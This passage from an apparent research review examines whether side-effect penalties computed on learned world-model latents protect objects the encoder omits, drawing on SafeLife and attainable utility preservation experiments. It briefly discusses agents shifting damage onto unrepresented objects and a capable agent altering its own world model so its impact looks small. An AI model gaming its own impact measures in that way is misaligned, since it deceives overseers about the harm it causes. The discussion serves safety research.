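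The test of prediction quality is a weak measure of how well a model represents any single object. Kipf and colleagues checked whether the predicted latent was closer to the true next state than to a set of reference states. Five blocks on a 5-by-5 grid have about 6.4 million arrangements. If the model ignored one block, the other four could still be arranged in 303,600 ways. With 10,000 reference states, the chance that at least one matched the true state on those four blocks would be only about 3 percent. A model could therefore lose a block completely and still rank the right state first about 97 percent of the time.

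C-SWM also fixes the number of objects in advance, which *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) describes as a drawback. *Slot Structured World Models* (2024) replaces C-SWM's object extractor with a pretrained slot attention encoder. The transition model then learns to predict that encoder's slots, so it can't recover an object that the encoder merged into the background.

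### Higher scores with annotated objects

Human help makes dividing an image into objects easier. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) adds object information to STORM, one of the agents from the Pong experiment. A person marks the key objects in six frames of each Atari game. Cutie, a pretrained video segmentation model, then tracks these objects and represents each one as 2,048 numbers. The resulting agent, OC-STORM, learns to reconstruct these numbers as well as a 64-by-64 image. The ball in Pong covers very few pixels, but it now accounts for 2,048 of the numbers to reconstruct, compared with 12,288 for the whole image.

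The table shows scores on Atari 100k, a benchmark that limits training to 100,000 frames of play. Random play scores 0 percent and a human player scores 100 percent. In 13 of the 26 games, the segmentation models could consistently find every object that mattered to the agent's decisions.

| Agent | Mean, 26 games | Median, 26 games | Mean, objects detectable | Mean, other games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
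| DreamerV3 | 106.6 | 33.2 | 144.0 | 69.2 |
| DreamerV3 with Cutie's object vectors | 119.4 | 42.6 | 160.8 | 78.0 |
| STORM | 114.2 | 42.5 | 147.7 | 80.8 |
| STORM with Cutie's object vectors (OC-STORM) | 134.8 | 43.8 | 186.2 | 83.4 |
| STORM with SAM 2's object vectors | 124.6 | 35.0 | 175.9 | 73.3 |
| STORM with Cutie's masks | 107.2 | 35.5 | 142.4 | 72.0 |

OC-STORM beat STORM in 18 games and lost in seven, but its median score was hardly higher. Most of the gain came from games where the segmentation model Cutie could find the objects, which suggests that the object vectors caused the gain. Masks of the same objects didn't help, which Zhang, Jelley and colleagues attribute to the masks' low resolution and noise.

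Hollow Knight, a modern game with elaborate moving backgrounds, shows the problem more clearly. STORM redrew the background accurately but failed to draw the boss the player has to fight. OC-STORM, given 12 annotated frames per boss, had a higher average score than STORM against each of the six bosses. It won 48 percent of fights against the Mage Lord, compared with 5 percent for STORM, but only 55 percent against the God Tamer, compared with STORM's 70 percent. These averages come from three training runs per boss.

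The agents differ in more than object structure. OC-STORM also gets a pretrained vision model, human annotations and higher-resolution images through Cutie, which receives Atari frames at 420 by 320 pixels.

Zhang, Jelley and colleagues trained a decoder to redraw frames of Boxing from the two players' object vectors alone, and it drew both players in the right places and poses. This shows that Cutie's vectors contain the players' positions and poses, but not that the world model's latent keeps them. The test also covered only objects that someone had annotated.

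### Slots or pretrained features?

*Underwater C3-JEPA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with LeWorldModel. It trained an object-centric model and LeWorldModel on the same simulated recordings of an underwater robot gripping sunken objects, froze both, and trained identical probes on their latents. The table shows the probes' average errors.

| Model | Gripper's joint angles | Target's relative position | Target's yaw |
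|---|---|---|---|
| C3-JEPA | 4.90° | 0.60 m | 6.50° |
| LeWorldModel | 9.81° | 0.79 m | 13.82° |

This is better evidence than a game score because it measures variables in the latent. But all three variables are part of the task, and the models differ in much more than their slots. C3-JEPA uses features from a frozen DINOv3 encoder, learns to reconstruct them, and receives rough masks of the target and gripper. LeWorldModel learned from scratch without any of these. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the object-centric supervision, which is plausible, but the pretrained features could account for much of it.

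Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, come closer to separating the effect of slots from that of pretrained features. They compared a slot-based world model with LeWorldModel and with DINO-WM, which uses similar pretrained features without slots. When objects in PushT changed in appearance, the slot model had the highest success rates, DINO-WM's fell moderately and LeWorldModel's collapsed. The researchers conclude that pretrained features were the main source of robustness. All three models failed when an object's shape changed.

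The slots did matter for planning. Nazirjonov and colleagues trained world models on versions of one slot encoder saved at successive points in its training, and kept the dynamics model and planner the same. On PushT, planning success correlated at 0.96 with how well the slots separated the objects, although the gains levelled off once separation was good. Later versions of the encoder may also have improved in other ways, so this correlation probably overstates the effect of separation.

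The study also shows that good planning doesn't require clean slots. The encoder VideoSAUR split objects across slots and mixed them with the background, but plans based on it still succeeded 74.7 percent of the time, compared with 84.7 percent for the better encoder. When the model with VideoSAUR also received direct readings of the agent's own state (proprioception) and was trained with a masking objective, its success rate rose to 85.3 percent. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that a model has separated the objects, and even weaker evidence for objects the planner doesn't use. On the cube task, where the objects are small relative to the scene, even the usual measures of slot quality became less informative.

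Daniel and colleagues compared a particle-based model with a baseline that has the same architecture and number of parameters but uses fixed patches instead of particles. They scored predicted videos by LPIPS, a measure of visual difference where lower is better. The particle model scored better on recordings of robot arms from the Sketchy dataset (0.070 against 0.113) and on Super Mario (0.035 against 0.087). On BAIR, another set of robot recordings, the scores were almost equal (0.062 against 0.063).

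These scores cover the whole image, so a missing vase would hardly affect them. The control results are more mixed. In cube-pushing tests, a policy built on the particle model nearly matched the best specialised method with one cube (93 percent success against 95) but fell behind with more cubes. Neither the image scores nor the control results show whether particles keep variables that the patches lose.

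### Who picks the objects?

OC-STORM's annotators marked only two to four objects per game. Zhang, Jelley and colleagues compare this to explaining the rules to a new player and see "no reason not to inform agents of key objects". That is fair for a game, but someone preparing a robot to carry a box would mark the box, the gripper and the goal, and would mark a vase only if they had already thought of it. OC-STORM's ordinary image latent could still encode the vase, but the reconstruction loss doesn't ensure that it is kept.

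The underwater model has the same bias in its structure. Three of its six slots are for the target, the gripper and the robot's own frame, which leaves three for everything else. The model combines views of the target and gripper from all the cameras, but its predictions use the three free slots from the rear camera only. An object that the robot is about to hit would be missing from the predictions if only the front camera could see it.

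When Yang and colleagues trained the same architecture without the rough masks that supplied human guidance, its slots matched the two task objects much less closely. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match score fell from 0.90 to 0.09 for the target and from 0.88 to 0.12 for the gripper. Yet reconstruction improved, with the error falling from 0.0186 to 0.0157. If slots can miss the target of a salvage operation while reconstructing the scene better, designers can't count on them to capture an object outside the task, such as a vase.

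General segmentation models, such as Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), are another source of objects. SAM outlines objects in photographs without information about an agent's reward, so it shouldn't favour the box over the vase. When Zhang, Jelley and colleagues tried it on the game Hollow Knight without annotations, it roughly distinguished the objects but often drew the boundaries at a scale that didn't suit the game. Without a task, it's hard to tell whether a bunch of flowers, its vase and the table beneath them should count as one object or three.

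Geusen and Konukoglu (2026), in *Mask-Supervised Object-Centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA*, report more encouraging results for photographs. Their encoder learns to represent the same object similarly in differently altered views and to distinguish it from other objects in the same image. It needs masks only during training. The table compares sources of masks, and higher scores are better. Superpixels are regions that a simple algorithm finds without learning what objects look like.

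| Training masks | Grouping patches by object | Tracking objects in video | Classifying objects | Recognising an object in new settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary LeJEPA) | 0.287 | 0.613 | 0.419 | 0.556 |
| Drawn by people | 0.422 | 0.691 | 0.563 | 0.783 |
| SAM | 0.424 | 0.691 | 0.582 | 0.667 |
| Superpixels | 0.381 | 0.605 | 0.512 | 0.676 |

SAM's masks did about as well as human ones on three of the four tests. This suggests that designers could train an object-centric encoder without choosing the objects themselves, although each result comes from a single run. Masks alone were not enough, since DetCon, an earlier contrastive method, scored only 0.303 at grouping patches despite using the same human masks and training for longer.

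The method averages its main loss over objects, so a vase that counts as an object has the same weight as a sofa. But an object counts only if its mask covers more than 16 by 16 pixels. A vase that covers 3 by 3 pixels in an image 64 pixels wide is too small, though it would cover about 22 by 22 in an image 480 pixels wide. Even at that size, the loss that separates objects might miss the vase, because it assigns a patch to an object only if the object's mask covers more than half of the patch. If the vase is centered where four patches meet, it covers 47 percent of each, and this loss treats all four as background.

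### Recording damage to an object

A slot for the vase is useful to an impact measure only if the slot changes when the vase breaks. *SCOUT* (Raj and Xiao, 2026) describes a planner for robots that reach into cluttered shelves. The segmentation model SAM3D proposes the objects without using the reward, which should help to include bystanders. But each slot contains only seven numbers: three for the object's centre, three for its size and one for the probability that it exists. The world model can predict changes to the centre but keeps the other four numbers fixed, so it could predict that the robot will push a vase aside but not that the vase will break.

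Training can also remove such changes from a richer description. Geusen and Konukoglu cut objects out of photographs, flip, rotate and resize them, and paste them into other photographs. The encoder learns to give the copies similar representations, which helps it recognise an object in a new setting. This training may also give a jug lying on its side much the same representation as an upright one. A penalty based on that representation might miss a spilled jug even though the jug has its own entry in the latent.

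In Breakout, the agent breaks bricks in a wall, which is close to real damage. Cutie treated the whole wall as one object, and including that object could lower the agent's score. Zhang, Jelley and colleagues suspect that current segmentation models are not sensitive enough to small changes within an object. If so, the wall's vector would record that there is a wall but contain little information about which bricks are gone.

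*When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (2025) describes a particle-based model that reconstructed and predicted well but sometimes made policy learning unstable when objects interacted. The paper suggests that this happens because contact briefly disturbs the slots and slots occasionally switch objects. If a vase and a cup swapped slots, a penalty that compares the latents slot by slot would register a large change even though nothing in the room had moved.

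An object can also disappear from the description. Cutie may lose track of an object that looks too different from how it did in the annotated frames, and OC-STORM then replaces the object's vector with zeros. This could well happen when a vase shatters, so a penalty on changes in the vector would probably register the damage. But the vector could also drop to zero when the robot's arm passes in front of an intact vase.

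## Side-effect penalties computed on learned latents

A penalty on latent distance misses a broken vase if the encoder doesn't represent the vase. But impact measures that compare what the agent could still achieve can detect the damage even then.

Suppose the encoder records only the robot's position. The designer chooses reaching the window as a test goal, with a reward of 1 on arrival that shrinks by 3 percent with every step. The robot can get there in 4 steps, so the goal is worth 0.97⁴ = 0.885. If the robot breaks the vase, it has to go around the water and shards, which takes 10 steps and lowers the goal's value to 0.97¹⁰ = 0.737. The loss of 0.148 counts toward the penalty, even though the goal depends only on the robot's position. If the vase had stood in a corner where its shards blocked nothing, the loss would have been zero.

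A second network usually has to estimate these values, and what it can learn depends on its input. If it receives the full image, it can learn that shards on the floor mean a longer trip. If it receives only the robot's position, a method that scores an action by the resulting latent can't detect the damage, because that latent is the same with or without the shards. Training on complete trips could still teach the network that a certain step at a certain spot tends to come before slow trips.

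Relative reachability, another measure of this kind, loses the vase if its targets are latents. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of impact measures, write it as

d(s ; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′ ; x) − R(s ; x), 0)

Here s is the actual state and s′ the baseline, R(s ; x) is how easily the agent can get from s to a state x, and the sum runs over all |S| possible states. If a robot can be in 100 positions and a vase can be whole or broken, there are 200 states. Breaking the vase puts the 100 states with a whole vase out of reach, so if travel time doesn't count, the penalty is 100/200 = 0.5. If the designer replaces the states with latents that record only the robot's position, there are 100 latents, the robot can still reach all of them, and the penalty is zero.

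In principle, a designer could avoid this by testing every possible goal, since one of them rewards keeping the vase whole. But goals built from a latent are a much smaller set. The same limit applies to value-equivalent models, which only have to be right about the functions they are trained on. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) describes the hope that an agent that stays able to pursue random goals also stays able to pursue the right one. Turner gives the example of an AI that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room. If the random goals depend only on large objects, losing the card may make no difference to any of them.

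### What optimisation does to omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a formal reason to expect an agent to degrade features that its objective omits. In the paper's model, people care about L attributes of the world, but the agent's objective includes only J of them. Each attribute has a lower bound, and because resources are limited, the attributes can't all keep rising together. The first theorem is that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in that state.

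The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum in the final state, the agent could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

A second theorem gives conditions under which people end up arbitrarily badly off, whatever algorithm the agent uses. Roughly, any state of the world that is extreme enough must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute omitted from the objective must be able to fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these the objective includes, people eventually end up worse off than at the start.

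Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also supports the use of impact measures. If an agent has a suitably chosen objective and holds every attribute that the objective omits at its starting value, any gain in the objective is a real gain for people. But this guarantee requires holding all the omitted attributes fixed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is difficult when the set is large and unknown. A penalty computed from a latent can at best hold fixed the attributes that the latent records, so it does not protect the others.

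A penalty computed on an incomplete latent can even shift damage to objects the latent omits. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in 4 steps by knocking over a large vase, in 5 by knocking over a small one, or in 8 by going around both. Without a penalty, it takes the shortest route and breaks the large vase. If the latent records only the large vase and the penalty for breaking it outweighs one extra step, the robot breaks the small one instead.

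### Can an agent exploit what it doesn't perceive?

One reply is that an agent with no information about a vase can't aim for it, so it can break the vase only by accident. If the vase is somewhere different each day and the agent's input doesn't show where, the agent's route can't depend on the vase's location. This rules out the most deliberate kinds of exploitation, such as dismantling a vase for parts.

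*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) describes an agent that pushes a box across a room containing a rug and a vase. The agent's state consists of two coordinates and whether it is pushing the box, so it leaves out the rug and the vase. The fastest route crosses the rug, so the agent dirties it, and this can happen on every trip. Training on reward favours this route because it is short, and the agent can learn it without any information about what is on the floor.

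They also tested whether human feedback would help. When the agent only stopped taking actions that people had disapproved of, side effects did not fall, because it could take other actions that were just as bad. Feedback worked better when the agent learned to predict side effects in new situations, but what it can learn depends on what the state includes. If the state omits the vase, the agent can learn to avoid a location, but it can't learn that the location is safe again once someone moves the vase.

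Saisubramanian and Zilberstein propose that people rearrange the room, for example by covering the rug or moving the vase into a corner. After seeing at most five sample trips, the simulated designer could choose a change that prevented the side effects without altering the agent's policy. In a survey with 180 valid responses, about 74 percent of respondents were willing to put down a protective sheet for a household robot. This approach doesn't require the agent to perceive the vase, but it does require a person to notice the risk.

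Saisubramanian and colleagues write in their survey that two impact measures, attainable utility preservation and a related penalty on interference with future tasks, assume the agent's state representation is good enough to calculate the deviation they penalize. They write that these methods are not directly applicable where the representation doesn't match the environment.

The reply is weakest when the policy has information that the penalty's encoder leaves out. Designers could easily build such an agent, for instance by giving the policy sharp images but computing the penalty from a short latent to save time. The policy's behaviour can then depend on the vase. If breaking the vase saves two steps and incurs no penalty, while every other shortcut is penalised, training will tend to favour breaking it. The remaining damage would then be concentrated in whatever the encoder omits.

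Naiff and Goel point out two further problems with computing impact from an agent's own imperfect world model. When the model changes, what counts as impact can change too, and a capable agent has a reason to change its model so that its impact looks small. They describe the literature on both problems as lacking.

### A test in SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli come closest to testing these arguments in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). They penalised an agent using a one-dimensional latent, and its side effects fell substantially.

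They used SafeLife, a set of grid worlds that Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built on Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. The agent can move, create or destroy a neighbouring cell, or do nothing. It earns reward for building patterns on marked squares or for removing red cells. The board also has fragile green patterns that, like the vase, are controllable but irrelevant to reward. Pendharkar's planted bit vanished from plain JEPA's latent when it had the same two properties.

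The side-effect score compares where the green cells are at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. It is an earth mover's distance, the smallest total change needed to turn one arrangement into the other. In Wainwright and Eckersley's version, moving a cell by x squares counts as tanh(x/5), which is 0.20 for one square and nearly 1 for long distances. Adding or removing a cell counts as 1. They say training on this score would be cheating, because a safe agent has to avoid side effects without knowing the test.

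Turner and colleagues trained on attainable utility preservation (AUP) instead, which replaces the reward R with

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/N) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The designer chooses N auxiliary rewards. Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest total discounted reward of type i that the agent could expect to collect after taking action a in state s. The penalty is λ times the average size of the change in these values when the agent takes action a instead of doing nothing (∅). It counts gains as well as losses, which, according to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular abilities.

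Turner and colleagues prove that easily reversible changes can only have a small effect on these values. With rewards between 0 and 1 and their discount of 0.97, the values of two states differ by at most 1 if the agent can move from either state to the other in one step. The limit is about 8.8 if the slower direction takes ten steps, and 33.3 if the agent cannot get back. These are upper limits, so an irreversible change may still receive no penalty if it makes no difference to the chosen rewards.

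An earlier version of AUP gave every state a random reward, which would be very hard to learn in SafeLife because it has billions of states. The new version takes its auxiliary reward from an encoder:

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps and collects images of the game.
2. A variational autoencoder learns to reconstruct shrunken greyscale copies of these images from a single latent number.
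3. This number becomes the only auxiliary reward, and a network spends a million steps learning its Q-values.
4. A new agent trains on the penalised reward for 3.9 million steps, while λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

So the auxiliary goal is to keep one number as high as possible, whatever it represents. The table compares the penalised agent with one trained with the same algorithm (PPO) but no penalty.

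| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Reward, compared with the unpenalised agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns, with cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The agents were tested on the same sets of eight levels they trained on. Results also varied between sets. On the easiest building task, the penalised agent's side effects were just over half of the unpenalised agent's in a later experiment with the same default settings, compared with 28 percent in the main experiment.

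Turner and colleagues also tried penalizing the number of cells that differed from the start of the level. This penalty used the game's true state, so no encoder could lose the green cells. That helped on the tasks where the board didn't change by itself, where the penalty did well on side effects and clearly beat AUP at removing red cells and on the harder building task. But it always earned less reward. When cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned none, because comparing the board with its starting state also penalized changes the agent had not caused.

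### What did the one number represent?

Turner and colleagues report no probe for the green cells, so we don't know whether the latent contained any information about them, but it can't have contained much. Each cell fills 14 by 14 pixels of a 350-by-350 image, or 0.16 percent, a slightly smaller share than the 3-by-3-pixel vase fills in a 64-by-64 image. Converting the image to greyscale also removes the colour that distinguishes green cells from others, leaving only any difference in brightness.

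A single number also holds too little information to record which of 20 patterns are still intact. That record takes 20 bits, so the autoencoder's latent would need about a million distinguishable values, and its noise would have to be about a millionth of its range.

The number probably encoded something coarser. If it tracked the overall brightness of the image, for example, it would fall slightly whenever the agent destroyed living cells of any colour. A penalty based on it could protect green patterns without distinguishing them from anything else. The number might also have encoded which of the eight levels the agent was in, but nobody has checked either guess.

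The policy, however, had access to the green cells. According to the paper, the auxiliary rewards were computed from the shrunken images, while all other learning used the game's internal state. The policy therefore had more information than the penalty's encoder, which should make exploitation easiest. Yet side effects fell on all four tasks. This is real evidence against the view that a penalty can protect only what its latent records. It is weaker evidence about strong optimisers, because the training was short and the green cells were mostly in the way.

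Turner and colleagues then varied the length of the latent from 1 to 64 numbers. Side effects usually increased with longer latents, which suggests that missing information was not the main problem. When the latent had more than one number, the auxiliary reward was a random weighted sum of them. Such rewards were harder to learn, which probably made the Q-value estimates worse. However, when every episode took place on a new level, a latent of 16 numbers showed signs of reducing side effects significantly without lowering the reward.

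Using four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than using one, although adding rewards had reduced side effects in the earlier grid worlds. These results suggest that how well the agent can learn the values may matter as much as what the latent retains.

### Why did the penalty work?

Turner and colleagues suspect that the values of different goals are correlated. Destroying a pattern removes options, so it may make many goals harder to achieve, including the one the designer chose. If so, one arbitrary goal could stand in for many others, and the encoder would not have to record the fragile objects.

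That explanation is plausible for SafeLife, where every living cell affects its neighbours and can set off changes far away. In a household, though, a broken ornament or a lost photograph may matter a great deal to its owner but barely affect anything else the robot can do. The explanation therefore gives little reason to expect similar success with objects whose value doesn't depend on their use.

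Turner and colleagues also suggest that the penalty guided the agent towards the task, an effect known as reward shaping. On the easiest task, the unpenalised agent took 2 million steps to converge. The penalised agent matched it after 1.4 million steps of training on the penalised reward, not counting the 1.1 million steps spent preparing the penalty. An agent that learns the task well may wander less and so do less damage.

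The length of the episodes gives a rough check. On the task with cells appearing at random, the penalised agent's episodes were 67 percent as long as the unpenalised agent's, and it caused 39 percent of the side effects. Per step, that is 58 percent, so shorter episodes could account for part of the improvement. On the harder building task the episodes were longer, about 780 steps compared with 472, and side effects still fell to 63 percent, or 38 percent per step. Finishing faster can't explain that result. (Damage need not grow in proportion to time, so these per-step figures are only approximate.)

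Simple caution might explain this result. Any action except doing nothing can be penalised, even if the Q-values are mostly noise, and this would discourage the agent from disturbing anything. Raising the final λ to 0.5 made the agent more conservative, and at higher values it stopped moving. On the harder building task, the plain distance penalty also led to episodes of about 780 steps, which suggests both penalties slowed the agent down in a similar way. But caution alone doesn't explain why the penalised agent earned more reward on two tasks.

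As a control, Turner and colleagues replaced the encoder with a random weighted sum of the shrunken image's pixels. On the task with cells appearing at random, this cut side effects by 48 percent and earned as much reward as the encoder's version. On the other three tasks, it reduced side effects only slightly or not at all, so the encoder usually contributed something that a random function didn't. The comparison isn't clean, though, because in the published settings λ is 0.001 for the random version but rises to 0.1 for the encoder's.

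### Inferring preferences from the state of a room

An agent could work out which changes people would mind, instead of penalising change in general. If a vase is still intact when a robot enters the room, people have probably been taking care not to break it. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extends this idea to learned features with a method called Deep RLSP.

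The method assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of features, θ · φ(s), and searches for the weights θ that best explain the state it observes. It simulates backwards to guess what the person did before, then simulates forwards from that earlier point using its current guess at θ. The weights change in proportion to

(features along the backward simulation) − (features along the forward simulation)

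If the current guess is that the person wants the vase broken, the forward simulation breaks it, while the backward simulation starts from an intact vase. The difference between the two lowers the reward for broken vases.

All this depends on the features φ. If they are the same for whole and broken vases, the two simulations don't differ in whether the vase is broken, as far as φ can represent, and no choice of θ can express a preference for one over the other. Lindner and colleagues considered learning the features from the same signal but concluded that a single observed state contains too little information, so they used a variational autoencoder instead.

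They did test the method in a grid world with a vase, and it learned to avoid breaking the vase. But for this test they replaced feature learning with handwritten features, including a count of broken vases. They explain that self-supervised learning should not be expected to find the necessary features in such simple worlds, where doors, for example, are just locations with nothing to mark them as important. The experiment therefore shows that the inference works once the features include the vase.

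The same test shows that the form of a feature also matters. A simpler method sets each weight in proportion to the feature's value in the observed state. That state has no broken vases, so the broken-vase count gets a weight of zero and the agent ignores the vase. Lindner and colleagues expect that counting unbroken vases instead would probably have solved the problem. The two counts carry the same information if the total number of vases does not change, so a probe could score perfectly on either one.

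Deep RLSP used learned features in simulated robot tasks, such as making a cheetah run or balance on one leg. It could imitate the balancing fairly well from a single observed state. But these tasks have no bystander objects, and the autoencoder that learned the features took the robot's physical state as input, not an image. Its latent had 30 numbers, more than the input, so it did not have to compress anything.

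Lindner and colleagues got worse results with a world model that learned its latent and its dynamics together. The inferred rewards and policies worked inside the model but not in the environment. They say that Deep RLSP can also be used to avoid side effects, but they did not test this with learned features.

### Newer methods

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 contain parts of an impact measure for learned latents. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, train a model to predict the difference that an action makes:

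Δz = zᵃ − z^∅

One training method runs a simulator twice from the same saved state, once with action a and once with a reference action, and trains the model to predict the difference between the two resulting latents. For a version of LeWorldModel, this lowered the error in predicted latent effects by 28.4 percent compared with a control trained on the same data. On separate tests with altered physics, the error for effects fell by about 20 percent. Training this way from scratch made ordinary predictions less accurate, but fine-tuning an existing model did not.

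The length of Δz, with inaction as the reference, would be a natural impact penalty. But it would leave out any change the encoder doesn't represent, so it could miss the broken vase even if the model predicted Δz perfectly.

*DWM* (2026) separates a predicted change into what would have happened anyway and what the agent's action added. The first part is the predicted change under a zero action, and the second is the remainder. This could keep an impact measure from counting a passing cloud as the agent's effect. But a zero action isn't always harmless. Wainwright and Eckersley note that a driving agent with inaction as its baseline might conclude that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive choice.

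*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) is closer to AUP. Before acting, its agent estimates the value of the outcome in imagined situations and compares it with the value of doing nothing for one step. The method aims to penalise only negative effects. Like AUP, it can protect an object only if damage to that object changes the estimated values.

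A designer who has a list of state variables can avoid the encoder. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) penalises a skill for changing any variable other than its target. For a variable that ranges from 0 to k, the weight is λ/k, so the largest possible change in each variable carries the same penalty. Breaking a vase would count as much as moving the robot across an entire room. This solves the problem of small objects, but only for variables on the list.

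Labels can also force a latent to encode the variable. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) trains an autoencoder with an additional loss that pulls together the latents of states with the same safety label and pushes those of safe and unsafe states at least a chosen distance apart. If someone labels states with a broken vase as unsafe, their latents should end up well away from those of safe states where the vase is whole. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) trains a latent to predict safety violations as well as reward. Both methods need someone to decide in advance what counts as unsafe.

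### The missing experiment

No published study seems to both probe a latent for the objects at risk and measure the side effects of an agent whose penalty is computed on that latent. Researchers who probe latents mostly measure only prediction or task performance, while Turner and colleagues measured side effects without probing the latent.

SafeLife would suit such a study because researchers can read the state of every green cell from the simulator. They could train several encoders, each with a different objective, probe each one for the green cells, and use each in the same penalty. If better probe scores went with fewer side effects, that would support the concern about missing variables, though other differences between the encoders might also explain the result.

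A more direct test would be to paint the green cells out of the images before they reach the encoder, in both training and use, and change nothing else. If side effects still fell to 28 percent on the easiest task, the protection could not have come from information about green cells in the latent. If side effects rose to the level of the unpenalised agent, the one-number latent must have contained more information about those cells than its length suggests.
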